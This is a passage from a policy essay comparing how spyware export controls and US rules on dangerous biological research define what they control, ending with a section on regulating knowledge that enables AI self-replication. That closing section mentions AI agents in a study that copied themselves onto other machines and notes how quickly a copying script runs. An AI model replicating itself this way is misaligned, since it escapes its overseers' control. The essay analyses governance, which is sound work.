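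The controls also posed a problem for penetration testers, who attack a client's systems, with the client's agreement, to find weaknesses. Their tools generate and deliver exploits, which is what the entry for tools described. Privacy International admitted it did not know whether large commercial developers of such tools would need licences. It placed some hope in the words "specially designed", but noted that most countries had not defined them. The Just Security writers doubted that the tiers could be separated at all. They asked whether the controlled item would be the single line of code that installs the spyware, and what use regulating that would be.

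Negotiators had told researchers not to worry that the control would cover exploits, but those assurances did not bind the officials who later applied it. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) reports that some governments now read the control as covering exploits. One official told Bromley and Brockmann that it covers vulnerabilities and exploits unless they are part of a process for reporting flaws. A company that develops exploits for spyware makers also believes that it needs licences. This reading may well be good policy, since spyware relies on exploits.

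### The American proposal of 2015

The United States proposed a broad reading of the same words. In May 2015 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls on dual-use goods, published a draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The rule would require a licence for every destination except Canada. The Bureau stated that the controls covered penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. It would presume against a licence for anything with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". Penetration testers need to imitate both rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence on a machine, and zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

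The Bureau also withdrew almost all the standard exceptions under which companies had been exporting many of these products. To compensate, it expected to grant broad licences to certain kinds of customer, and it promised favourable treatment for American subsidiaries in most countries and for the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It admitted that it did not know how the rule would affect business, and asked companies whether the rule would interfere with legitimate research.

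Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a router made by a German firm. To get the firm to take her seriously, she writes an unpublished report explaining how to develop an exploit for it. Under the proposal, she would probably have needed a licence to send the report to the firm, the only company able to fix the router. She might also have needed one to show it to a foreign colleague at the next desk, because American export law treats some disclosures to foreign nationals as exports.

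The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments, and later summarised the complaints in *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters wrote that the entries were too broad and did not accurately describe the items they were aimed at. Many also objected to the licensing burden on legitimate business, and many warned that the control on technology could cripple security research. The Bureau tried to ease these concerns with a long list of questions and answers, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said the list had made the rule's scope more confusing. Human-rights groups that wanted controls on spyware joined the industry in opposing the rule, and the government abandoned it.

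The same words caused much less trouble in the EU, which had added them to its own list in 2014. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) reports that EU states handled between 7 and 25 licences a year for intrusion-software systems from 2015 to 2022. If officials had read the text as broadly as Bratus and colleagues feared, every exporter of antivirus software would have applied, and the numbers would surely have been far higher. Presumably officials read it narrowly, or companies didn't realise it might apply to them. The figures don't show how many researchers kept a finding to themselves to be safe. Still, they suggest that much of the damage in the American case would have come from the Bureau's additions, above all the licence requirement for nearly every country.

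The American government nevertheless decided that the text itself had to change, and in March 2016 Penny Pritzker, the commerce secretary, announced that it would try to remove the intrusion-software controls altogether. At the December meeting its negotiators, who now had technical experts with them, could not persuade the other 40 members even to narrow the wording. Because changes required consensus, the definition was hard to correct once it was on the list.

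Israel, which has a large spyware industry, tried to solve the problem by itself. It is not a Wassenaar member, but Hinck notes that its law automatically adopts every Wassenaar control. In early 2016 it tried to define intrusion software more rigorously, but a few months later it changed course and substantially cut back the licence requirements. Korzak describes its controls on intrusion software as weaker than those the Wassenaar members agreed in 2013.

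### The repairs of 2017

In December 2017, the Americans got most of what they wanted. The members kept the definition of intrusion software but changed the entries that depend on it.

| Item | Example | Licence under the 2013 text | Licence after 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion software | The spyware on the target's phone | No | No |
| Tools for intrusion software | The server from which an agency runs the spyware | Yes, for tools that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it | Yes, but "command and control" replaces operating and communicating. Authorised updates are exempt |
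| Technology for developing it | An unpublished account of how to get past a phone's defences | Yes | Yes, except for vulnerability disclosure and incident response |

"Command and control" is the security industry's term for directing malicious software remotely. It is much narrower than "communication with", which could describe a laboratory computer exchanging messages with a captured sample to study it.

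The exemption for updates addresses part of Bratus's complaint about patches. An updating program is exempt if it operates only with the permission of the system's owner or administrator, and if what it leaves behind is neither intrusion software nor a controlled tool. The drafters had evidently given up on finding a technical difference between a patch and an intrusion, so they based this part of the rule on authorisation instead.

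The exemptions for knowledge depend instead on who receives it and why. One covers vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to get it fixed. The other covers incident response, which means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. The researcher in Texas can now write to the router company. But if she compares notes with a friend in Brazil before either of them has contacted the manufacturer, the disclosure exemption may not apply, because the friend is not responsible for fixing the flaw. It also would not obviously cover a private training course on exploitation, though defenders take such courses as well as attackers. Hinck observed at the time that the broad definition still applied to legitimate tools that served neither exempt activity.

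### The American rules of 2021 and 2022

The Bureau waited until October 2021 to write the revised controls into American law, and this time it kept them close to the Wassenaar text. After another round of comments, it issued a final rule in May 2022 with the same basic structure. The biggest change from 2015 was a new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send the controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence.

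The exception does not apply to a short list of countries under the tightest American restrictions. For a longer list of countries, it excludes government customers, with some allowances for investigators and national incident-response teams in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. In a group of countries that includes China and Russia, it excludes most private customers as well. Banks, insurers, hospitals and American subsidiaries there can still receive intrusion-software tools, and anyone outside government can receive items for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

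Under the last limit, an exporter loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems "without authorization by the owner, operator or administrator". A company in Ohio can therefore sell a penetration-testing tool without a licence to a Brazilian bank that will run it on its own network. The company needs a licence to sell the same tool to another Brazilian customer if it has reason to know that the customer plans to break into a competitor's systems. A police force that plants spyware under a warrant acts lawfully but without the phone owner's permission, so that sale would presumably need a licence too.

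This matches the harm much better than "standard execution path" does, but it depends on what the seller knows about the buyer. A dishonest customer will describe its plans as authorised testing, and the seller has a commercial reason not to question that.

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would lead to 170 new licence applications a year, costing $2,520 in total at 29.6 minutes each and $30 an hour. In the existing product categories that the rule affected, American exporters had made 980 shipments in 2020, worth $39.1 million. Of these, 120 shipments, worth $1.9 million, had gone to countries where the exception would not apply, so similar shipments would now need licences. The Bureau had no records for the new categories, but estimated that 1,010 shipments would qualify for the exception and 50 would need a licence.

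That figure counts only the time spent filling in forms, and is probably less than a specialist lawyer would charge for advice on whether one product falls under the rule. The estimate for the new categories is also rough, because the Bureau derived it from the value of all American exports of telecommunications, computer and information services. Still, the figures show how far the Bureau had retreated from 2015, when every shipment of a controlled item beyond Canada would have needed permission.

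Published software and technology fall outside the American rules. A firm needs no licence to give away its penetration-testing tool on the internet, but may need one to sell a weaker tool privately. The exclusion protects researchers who publish, and a licence requirement would be unenforceable for something anyone can download. But it means the control on technology covers only what is unpublished, and most of the knowledge that enables replication is already in public manuals.

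### The proposal to control exfiltration instead

Bratus and colleagues had suggested a rule about permission in 2014. They proposed controlling *exfiltration software*, which secretly sends data out, instead of intrusion software. They reasoned that surveillance requires the person doing it to receive the target's data. A spy could let the data pile up on the device and collect it later, but that is impractical for large amounts and the target may notice.

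Their definition has two parts. A program is exfiltration software if its designers meant it to transmit data that it did not create, or that it derived from such data, unless one of three conditions holds:

- whoever created the data has given informed permission;
- a user or administrator of the computer has given informed permission;
- system software that a user or administrator set up has passed the data on as part of "routine and expected behavior".

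Software also counts if it is designed to send data out of a network and somebody installs or operates it without direction from a user or administrator of that network. Informed permission must be explicit, and the person giving it must be able to see the purpose and extent of the access and everyone who will receive the data.

This definition handles the earlier cases well. Detours, a firewall and a patching program can all rewrite other programs without being covered, because the definition no longer depends on rewriting. A penetration tester has the client's permission, whereas FinFisher runs without anyone's. Bratus and colleagues also checked web shops, online advertising, phone apps and the techniques that websites use to recognise a visitor's browser, and concluded that the definition would not cover any of them.

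Some of those conclusions look optimistic. Phone apps ask for permission to use a person's location, but many don't name everyone who will get the data. The definition requires them to, so read strictly, it would cover a fair part of the advertising business. The authors also say that the definition protects whistle-blowers because an employer has necessarily approved an employee's access to the documents, but that approval doesn't extend to sending the documents to a journalist. It is also unclear whose expectations determine what is "routine and expected", a question Bratus himself would raise about the word "standard" a year later.

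The definition would also miss some serious attacks, because malicious software that only destroys or encrypts files sends nothing out. Such software could still meet part (a) of the Wassenaar definition by modifying data. File-transfer programs are hard to classify because they exist to transmit data they did not create. Whether a transfer is exfiltration depends on who has agreed to it, and an export official has to decide before any transfer takes place. The proposal works best for products like FinFisher, which have no plausible use with the target's consent.

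The Wassenaar members did not adopt it, but President Biden's March 2023 order on commercial spyware used a similar idea. The order's definition, quoted by Bromley and Maletta, covers a complete, commercially sold software suite that gives the buyer remote access to a computer, without the consent of its user, administrator or owner, to take its contents, record through it or track it. The order limits what American agencies may buy, so the definition only has to work for a small number of products that the agencies can examine one at a time.

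### What the controls did to the spyware trade

It is hard to establish whether the repaired controls hurt the companies they were aimed at, because few governments publish which exports they license and refuse. The clearest sign of an effect is from 2017, when EU states refused 13 applications to export intrusion-software systems and granted 16 licences, so exporters evidently could not count on getting permission. But Bromley and Maletta warn that nobody outside the licensing offices knows what the products were, and some of the applications may have been for advanced penetration-testing tools.

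A licence requirement also prevents a sale only if an official refuses the licence. Bromley and Maletta cite a press report that the Greek government admitted to licensing Intellexa, a spyware company, to export its Predator product to Madagascar. Some of the most damaging uses of spyware involved no such licence decision. A European Parliament inquiry reported in 2023 on EU governments that had used spyware against their own critics and opponents. Moving spyware from one EU country to another is generally not an export under EU rules, and spyware is not on the EU's list of especially sensitive goods that need a licence even for transfers within the EU.

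In 2021 the EU added a catch-all control for surveillance tools that fall outside the technical definitions. It is based largely on purpose, covering unlisted tools that may be intended for repression or serious violations of human rights. In principle this closes the gap, but by September 2025 Bromley and Maletta had found no report of any government or company invoking it. A company that learns its customer plans to torture people has little reason to tell the licensing office, which may not find out any other way.

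Companies can also move. FinFisher's maker reportedly shifted this part of its work to offices outside the Wassenaar countries after the controls came in, though other firms stayed and complied. Bromley and Maletta counted 43 spyware makers in 18 countries in August 2025, including 25 in Israel, Italy and India. By their table, 18 of the 43 were in countries outside the Arrangement, including 11 in Israel, although several of those countries copy its lists. Governments have also switched suppliers, turning from older ones such as FinFisher and Hacking Team to NSO Group, Cytrox and Candiru, according to the Carnegie Endowment's data on the spyware market. The trade was still thriving ten years after the controls. An Atlantic Council study cites Google's finding that spyware vendors were behind half of the zero-day exploits its researchers discovered in 2023.

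The measures with the most visible effect did not use the definition of intrusion software. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO Group and Candiru on its Entity List, which names companies that American firms may not supply without a licence, and it added Intellexa and Cytrox companies in 2023. The United States also imposed sanctions, visa restrictions and limits on government purchases. Bromley and Maletta report that observers widely credit the American measures with a significant effect on the companies, and NSO was still trying to get off the list in May 2025. A list of names is easy to apply and does not accidentally restrict researchers. But officials have to learn about misuse before they can list a company, and the company can start again under another name.

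Researchers disagree about how much these measures have achieved. Bromley and Maletta conclude that export controls and sanctions together have produced significant results, and they count the licence records as a gain because governments can now see who is selling what to whom. Korzak is more doubtful. In an article summarising *Managing Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, her paper for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, she argues that the Wassenaar controls have inherent limits because they cover only a small part of the spyware market, bind only members, and depend on each country to apply them. She also thinks that the fight over the definition delayed international progress for several years, during which the security industry's objections largely overshadowed the original concern about human rights. In a later article, *The Key Challenges of Governing Commercial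 Spyware* (Korzak, 2026), she writes of "marginal progress".

The evidence supports Korzak's view of the definition itself. Most of the results Bromley and Maletta can point to came from the measures against named companies, and nobody can say how much more spyware would have reached repressive governments without the licence requirement. The requirement probably stopped some sales, but the United States went about eight years without a working version of the rule, and its scope is still not entirely clear. In March 2026 Bromley and Brockmann still recorded concerns that the controls might catch penetration testing and vulnerability disclosure.

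Sellers have found business models that the drafters did not plan for. Some companies keep the spyware on their own servers and let the customer log in. Because the customer never downloads anything, governments disagree about whether this counts as an export. Others break into a target's mailbox for a client and hand over the contents, so the hacking tools never have to leave the seller's country.

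## How US policy defined dangerous biological research

The negotiators who wrote the intrusion-software control had to describe a kind of program, because a list of spyware products would soon have gone out of date. Organisms, however, have established names, and some are plainly more dangerous than others. From 2012 the US government's rules on dual-use research of concern (DURC) applied only to work with 15 named agents. In July 2026 the government stopped listing agents but kept its list of worrying results almost unchanged, so comparing the two policies shows fairly clearly what difference naming the agents had made.

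### Seven experiments of concern

In 2001 researchers in Australia reported that they had added one gene to mousepox, a virus that infects mice, to try to make the animals infertile. The altered virus instead killed them, including many that had been vaccinated against mousepox. Readers soon wondered whether the same method would work with smallpox.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, discussed the case in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). Its committee wanted scientists to review seven kinds of experiment before anyone carried them out or published the results. These "experiments of concern" were ones that would:

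- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen (a microbe that causes disease) more virulent, or make a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change which species a pathogen can infect;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- help somebody turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon.

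Only the last of these mentions weapons. People who develop vaccines and drugs do most of the others in the course of their work, and the committee did not limit the list to particular organisms. A hospital laboratory fits the second description if it grows a common skin bacterium in rising doses of an antibiotic to see how soon the drug stops working. The list was meant to prompt a closer look, and it was acceptable for that purpose, but it was too broad to work well as a rule.

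The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which in 2007 proposed that research deserved concern if scientists could reasonably anticipate that its results could be "directly misapplied" to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The word "directly" excludes a lot of research, because almost any discovery about how a virus enters a cell might help an attacker after another ten years of work, but few would help an attacker who had only the published paper. The proposal also did not hold researchers responsible for results they could not reasonably have anticipated, so the Australian team would probably have had nothing to report before it began.

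### Fifteen agents and seven kinds of result

The government adopted a similar definition in 2012, but the threat now had to be "significant" and its potential consequences "broad", according to ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the health department's emergency-preparedness office. The 2012 policy set out the duties of federal agencies, and a second policy in 2014 set out those of universities and other institutions that took federal money. Both applied only to seven kinds of experiment with any of 15 agents and toxins.

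The 15 were highly pathogenic bird flu, the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, the Ebola and Marburg viruses, two forms of the smallpox virus, the foot-and-mouth and rinderpest viruses, the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague, tularaemia, glanders and melioidosis, botulinum toxin, and the bacteria that produce it. The experiments were a revised version of the 2004 list, covering work that:

1. makes the agent's effects more harmful;
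2. disrupts immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine, without a clinical or agricultural justification;
3. makes it resist useful drugs or preventive treatments, or helps it escape detection;
4. makes it more stable, easier to transmit or easier to disperse;
5. changes which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. makes a host population more susceptible to it;
7. creates or re-creates a listed agent that has died out.

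Suppose a laboratory wants to know how anthrax bacteria become resistant to ciprofloxacin, a standard treatment. It grows them in slowly rising doses of the drug and sequences the genomes of the survivors. Anthrax is on the list and the experiment produces resistance, so the work meets both parts of the test. A university committee then has to decide whether the results could be directly misapplied. If it thinks so, the laboratory can still go ahead under a plan to reduce the risk, for example by using a weakened strain.

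If a second laboratory does the same work for the same purpose with tuberculosis bacteria and a tuberculosis drug, the policy does not apply and no federal review takes place, because tuberculosis is not on the list. Yet resistant tuberculosis is already a serious problem in hospitals. The policy also does not cover a third laboratory that only reads the genome of plague bacteria from a medieval grave, because reading a genome is not a listed experiment, even though the bacteria are a listed agent.

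This is a list-based definition, meaning that it names the controlled items or activities. Its advantage is that a university administrator with no training in biology can do the first part in a minute, and a colleague at another university will get the same answer. The drawback is that you can't tell much from a microbe's name about how dangerous an experiment with it is. As ASPR notes, institutions could choose to review work outside the list, but the government would not oversee it.

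### The bird flu papers

The list was largely a reaction to two experiments. The bird flu virus H5N1 did not spread easily from person to person, but it had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found ways to make versions of it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered an H5N1 virus, then passed it from ferret to ferret. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin combined part of H5N1 with a human flu virus.

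The advisory board reviewed both manuscripts in late 2011 and recommended that the journals leave out the details. In March 2012, it approved the revised version of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and that of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The board was divided over Fouchier's paper even though it had the finished results and a definition it had written itself. A researcher filling in a form before an experiment starts has far less information.

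*New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) describes the new funding requirements as a direct response to this controversy. The 15-agent list would have caught both experiments, because highly pathogenic bird flu was on it and easier transmission was one of the seven results. This is weak evidence that the list worked, because officials who write a list after a scare will naturally include whatever caused it.

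The Dutch government handled Fouchier's paper differently, through export controls like those on intrusion software. EU rules on dual-use goods cover technology for certain pathogens, and the government decided that Fouchier needed a licence to send his manuscript to the journal *Science* in the United States. He objected that the rules exempted basic scientific research, but applied and got the licence in April 2012. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement in court. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled that he had needed the licence because the research had a practical aim and so was not basic. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling the question.

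The court's reasoning would worry most disease researchers, since nearly all of them can name a practical aim for their work and usually have to when they apply for funding. The case also shows that such a control can be short-lived, because nothing was left to restrict once *Science* had published the paper.

### Attempts to do without the list

The second DURC policy came out on 24 September 2014 with the same 15 agents. The following month the White House paused new funding for certain experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The list did not include the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, even though they already worried the officials in charge of it. The Congressional Research Service says the NIH institute for infectious diseases sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered.

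The pause concerned "gain-of-function" research. In biology, a gain of function is any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and most such changes are harmless. In the policy debate, the term came to mean experiments that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. Guidance issued in January 2017 allowed agencies to fund these experiments again after a special review. It applied to research that scientists expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential, and it did not list specific organisms. Only the health department set up a review process.

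Reason (2025), an American magazine, reports that the department's panel reviewed only "a handful of experiments" and let almost all of them proceed without changes. Few projects may have been dangerous enough to need review. But NIH both funded the research and chose which projects to send to the panel, so it had obvious reasons to send few.

One study that never went to the panel has caused much of the argument since. Researchers working at the Wuhan Institute of Virology under a 2014 NIH grant gave a bat coronavirus called WIV1 the spike proteins of eight other coronaviruses. Spike proteins attach the virus to a cell. The modified viruses could infect human cells. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH reportedly judged that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 rules covered the project. Some critics think this was plainly wrong. Others defend the decision because the original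 WIV1 could also infect human cells, so they argue that the experiment had not enhanced anything.

Both sides were applying the word "enhance", which only has meaning in comparison with something. The 2017 guidance solved the problem of the missing name, but it required someone to decide what to compare a new virus with, and no table lists the answer. When the funder makes the comparison, a doubtful case is likely to fall outside the rules.

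### The policy of 2024

In May 2024 the White House tried to combine the two approaches. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defined two categories of research, each with three conditions a project had to meet.

Category 1 still had a list of agents, but a much longer one. It included every "select agent", meaning the pathogens and toxins that federal law already regulated most tightly, and most of the microbes in the two highest of the government's four risk groups. The number of kinds of result rose from seven to nine. The last condition was a judgement about whether an attacker could do serious harm with the results after "no, or only minor, modification", a phrase that replaced the word "directly".

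Category 2 dealt with potential pandemics. Instead of listing pathogens, it covered any that were likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause at least moderate disease, along with any microbe that an experiment might turn into such a pathogen. A project qualified only if the researcher also expected one of four outcomes: easier spread in humans, greater virulence in humans, better evasion of human immunity, or the revival or handling of an especially dangerous pathogen. Category 1 projects needed approval from the funding agency, while Category 2 projects also went to a panel in the department above it.

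The drafters also explained that an outcome is "reasonably anticipated" if specialists in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but an outcome that is technically possible but very unlikely does not count. This is about as good as such definitions get, although two honest virologists could still disagree about whether an experiment meets it.

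A footnote removed tuberculosis, HIV and several other microbes in the second-highest risk group from the Category 1 list. The drafters gave no reason in the footnote, but they had presumably noticed how many laboratories work on these diseases. When a policy of this kind covers too much, an official can easily fix it by deleting a name.

The new policy was fairly well received. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that it covered a wider range of experiments than the old rules but was narrower than a proposal from the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter controls, gave it an A minus in the *New York Times* (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He called it "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways", but was disappointed that the government would not tell the public more about the research it reviewed. Gigi Gronvall,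 a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University who has warned against impeding useful research, thought its success would depend on how health officials interpreted it. The policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered his officials to replace it.

### The order of May 2025 and the tuberculosis grants

The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. It defined this as research on a potentially disease-causing infectious agent or toxin "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". The research also had to be capable of causing "significant societal consequences" and to seek or achieve one of seven outcomes. These were nearly the same as the seven from 2012, but the definition was no longer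 limited to the 15 agents.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), universities had spent the previous year preparing for the 2024 rules. Two days after the order, NIH withdrew its instructions for those rules and told researchers to check their own projects for anything that might fit the new definition. The order gave the White House 120 days, until early September 2025, to write the replacement policy, but the policy took more than 14 months.

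In July 2025 NIH suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), an activist and research organisation that works on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects in ten states among them. NIH had classified 12 of these under the third outcome, resistance to drugs or evasion of detection. A letter from Matthew Memoli, the agency's deputy director, listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

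According to the group, most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium survive antibiotics or the immune system, and some were meant to weaken it. The group has an interest in getting the grants back, but the resistance experiments seem to be ordinary work in the field. To find which mutations defeat a drug, a laboratory usually has to grow bacteria that the drug no longer kills, which matches the third outcome. Tuberculosis was not on the list under the 2012 rules or the 2024 policy, so the question would not have come up.

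The definition was only part of the cause. The order also required the possibility of significant societal consequences, which should have let many of these studies through. Treatment Action Group, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that NIH reviewers had judged nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe and that Memoli overruled them. People at the same agency drew opposite conclusions from the same text and the same grants, and the more senior person's view prevailed. If the order had used a list, Memoli would first have had to add tuberculosis to it publicly.

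That month, the American Society for Microbiology led a protest letter describing the scope of the agencies' actions as "far broader than intended". Biosecurity organisations were more divided. NTI, a group that works to prevent catastrophic attacks and accidents, welcomed parts of the order in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, but warned that it threatened research that protects Americans from biological threats.

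### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July. The policy describes itself as a shift from the "previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach". Its definition is outcome-based, meaning that it depends on the harm that could result.

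It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere. The term now covers any work on a biological agent that aims at one of seven outcomes, produces one or runs a "substantial risk" of producing one, if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life;
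2. disrupting a beneficial immune response or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resist useful drugs or preventive treatments, or helping it escape detection;
4. making it more stable, easier to transmit or easier to disperse;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or re-creating any agent that has died out.

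This list differs little from the 2012 one. The second outcome no longer has an exception for work with a clinical or agricultural justification, and the seventh no longer refers to listed agents. The addition of "substantial risk" also goes further than the 2025 order, which covered only research that sought or achieved an outcome. The biggest change is to the definition of a biological agent, which now covers any microbe, or part of one, that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or materials, so it includes bread mould.

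Whether research counts as dangerous therefore depends almost entirely on the phrase about consequences, which the policy defines as a substantially negative effect on an area such as public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. One example is an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system can't function properly. A much less alarming example is a loss of trade in an important farm product. Under the definition, the effect "could include an information hazard", so a dangerous publication may count even if no microbe escapes.

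A plant scientist might grow wheat rust, a fungus, in the presence of a fungicide to find out how soon it becomes resistant, so that farmers can change fungicides in time. Read literally, the policy may forbid federal funding for this experiment, because it produces resistance to an agriculturally useful treatment and a resistant strain that escaped could damage the wheat trade. A sensible reviewer would probably reply that such strains arise in fields anyway, so the laboratory's would make no difference. She would have to rely on her own estimate of the consequences, because the list of seven outcomes has no criterion for this.

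The table compares the main policies on four experiments. The 2024 policy is there for comparison, as it never took effect.

| Experiment | 2012 and 2014 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets | Review | Review by the department | No federal money |
| Making anthrax bacteria resistant to a standard drug | Review | Review by the funding agency | Depends on the judgement about consequences |
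| Making tuberculosis bacteria resistant to a standard drug | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on the judgement about consequences |
| Giving a bat coronavirus new spike proteins | Not covered | Review if experts would expect a virus with pandemic potential | Depends on the judgement about consequences, but no federal money if the work is in China |

The newest of the three policies has the fewest gaps, but a tuberculosis researcher can't tell from reading it whether it covers her work, as she could with the other two.

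### Attestations and penalties

A scientist who applies for federal money must now state in writing whether her project meets the definition, and her institution must confirm the statement. A project that might produce one of the outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. It then needs an analysis of risks and benefits, a plan to prevent the dangerous result, and a recommendation from a new government-wide review body, which should normally answer within 90 days.

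The policy does not clearly separate research that needs review from research that is forbidden. A project goes to review if it "could potentially result in" an outcome and is forbidden if it has a "substantial risk" of achieving one. The policy defines potential as a non-trivial likelihood in the judgment of specialists, which is how the 2024 policy defined "reasonably anticipated", but it does not define when a risk becomes substantial. It also permits potential dangerous gain-of-function research after review, yet its definition of the required safety plan states that the plan is not a way to allow such research. Under a footnote, reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, but the footnote does not specify how much benefit would be enough.

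The penalties fall mostly on people who state that their work is not dangerous gain-of-function research. The review body may audit up to a quarter of these statements each year. An institution or researcher who breaks the rules can lose current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. Grant agreements must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This can expose violators to claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from those who defraud it. If an experiment unexpectedly starts to look like dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours, and can be penalised for failing to recognise it.

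A scientist who says her borderline project falls under the policy faces months of delay. If she says it doesn't and an auditor disagrees, she risks five years without funding. She may well decide to study something else. No agency would record that as a refusal, so the figures for rejected projects will understate how much research the policy stops.

Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. A team may write software that designs new viruses, and use it to design one, without breaching the policy. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the virus in a laboratory. This exemption is hard to square with the reference to information hazards, and the government has promised only to have a group of agencies monitor the combination of biology and AI. Developers who filter biological text out of their models'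 training data are trying to control something the policy does not regulate.

### Supporters, critics and the missing guidance

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya welcomed the policy as the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. He has also argued that funding agencies will no longer assess their own work. This addresses a weakness of the 2017 system, in which NIH chose the projects for review. But the new oversight body has limited independence, because the funding agencies set it up and it makes recommendations to them. According to Reason, the fully separate oversight that biosafety advocates consider ideal would need an act of Congress.

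Lipsitch, who had given the 2024 policy an A minus, was much less happy with its successor. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the ways officials could apply the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". He wants strict controls, and objects to the policy's vagueness rather than its aim. Gronvall was harsher, and thought the policy's purpose was to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease.

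Others object to prohibition itself. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the microbiology society argues for spending money on safer facilities and training instead. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes the consultant Brenna Doran, who asks what specific gap another committee would fill. The Wuhan study is one possible answer, since many people think the earlier system should have reviewed it and did not. The same article quotes a supporter, Vangie Dennis, who thinks the policy reduces risk while preserving support for science. Whether it does will depend almost entirely on how reviewers interpret the phrase about consequences.

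Agencies were supposed to explain this in guidance. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) gives deadlines of 90 days for the review body and 120 days for the guidance, or October and November 2026. The policy is inconsistent on timing, because its opening section allows 180 days, or until January 2027. NIH announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that suspended projects would stay suspended until both the guidance and the review body were in place. In August, NIH (2026) released for comment a separate draft biosafety policy, which covers safe working practices for all biohazards.

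Forty projects were still waiting in the summer of 2026, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of Reardon's report. Some of the other suspended projects puzzled scientists even more because they studied the antibodies the immune system makes against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly.

### What systems administration lacks

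In biology, officials might be right to start with a list of dangerous items and keep it up to date. The 2024 policy had a longer list, a separate category for unlisted pandemic threats, and the approval of people who usually disagree. But its drafters could draw on three things that someone writing a rule about knowledge that enables AI self-replication would not have.

US policy identified dangerous biological agents by name. A laboratory knows whether it has anthrax, and most laboratories have none. A similar list for AI self-replication would have to include remote-login programs, file-transfer programs and inference servers, which are on a very large share of the world's servers. Removing these everyday items would leave little except kits built for spreading copies, and Air and colleagues' agents replicated without such a kit.

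US policy on dangerous biological research also covered physical samples. Its exemption for computational work makes some sense because a biological virus that exists only as data can't infect anyone. Making a real one takes equipment, materials and skilled people, so the government can wait until that stage to intervene. Software has no such stage, because a script that describes how to copy a model to another machine also does the copying, and anyone with a login and a suitable computer can run it within minutes.

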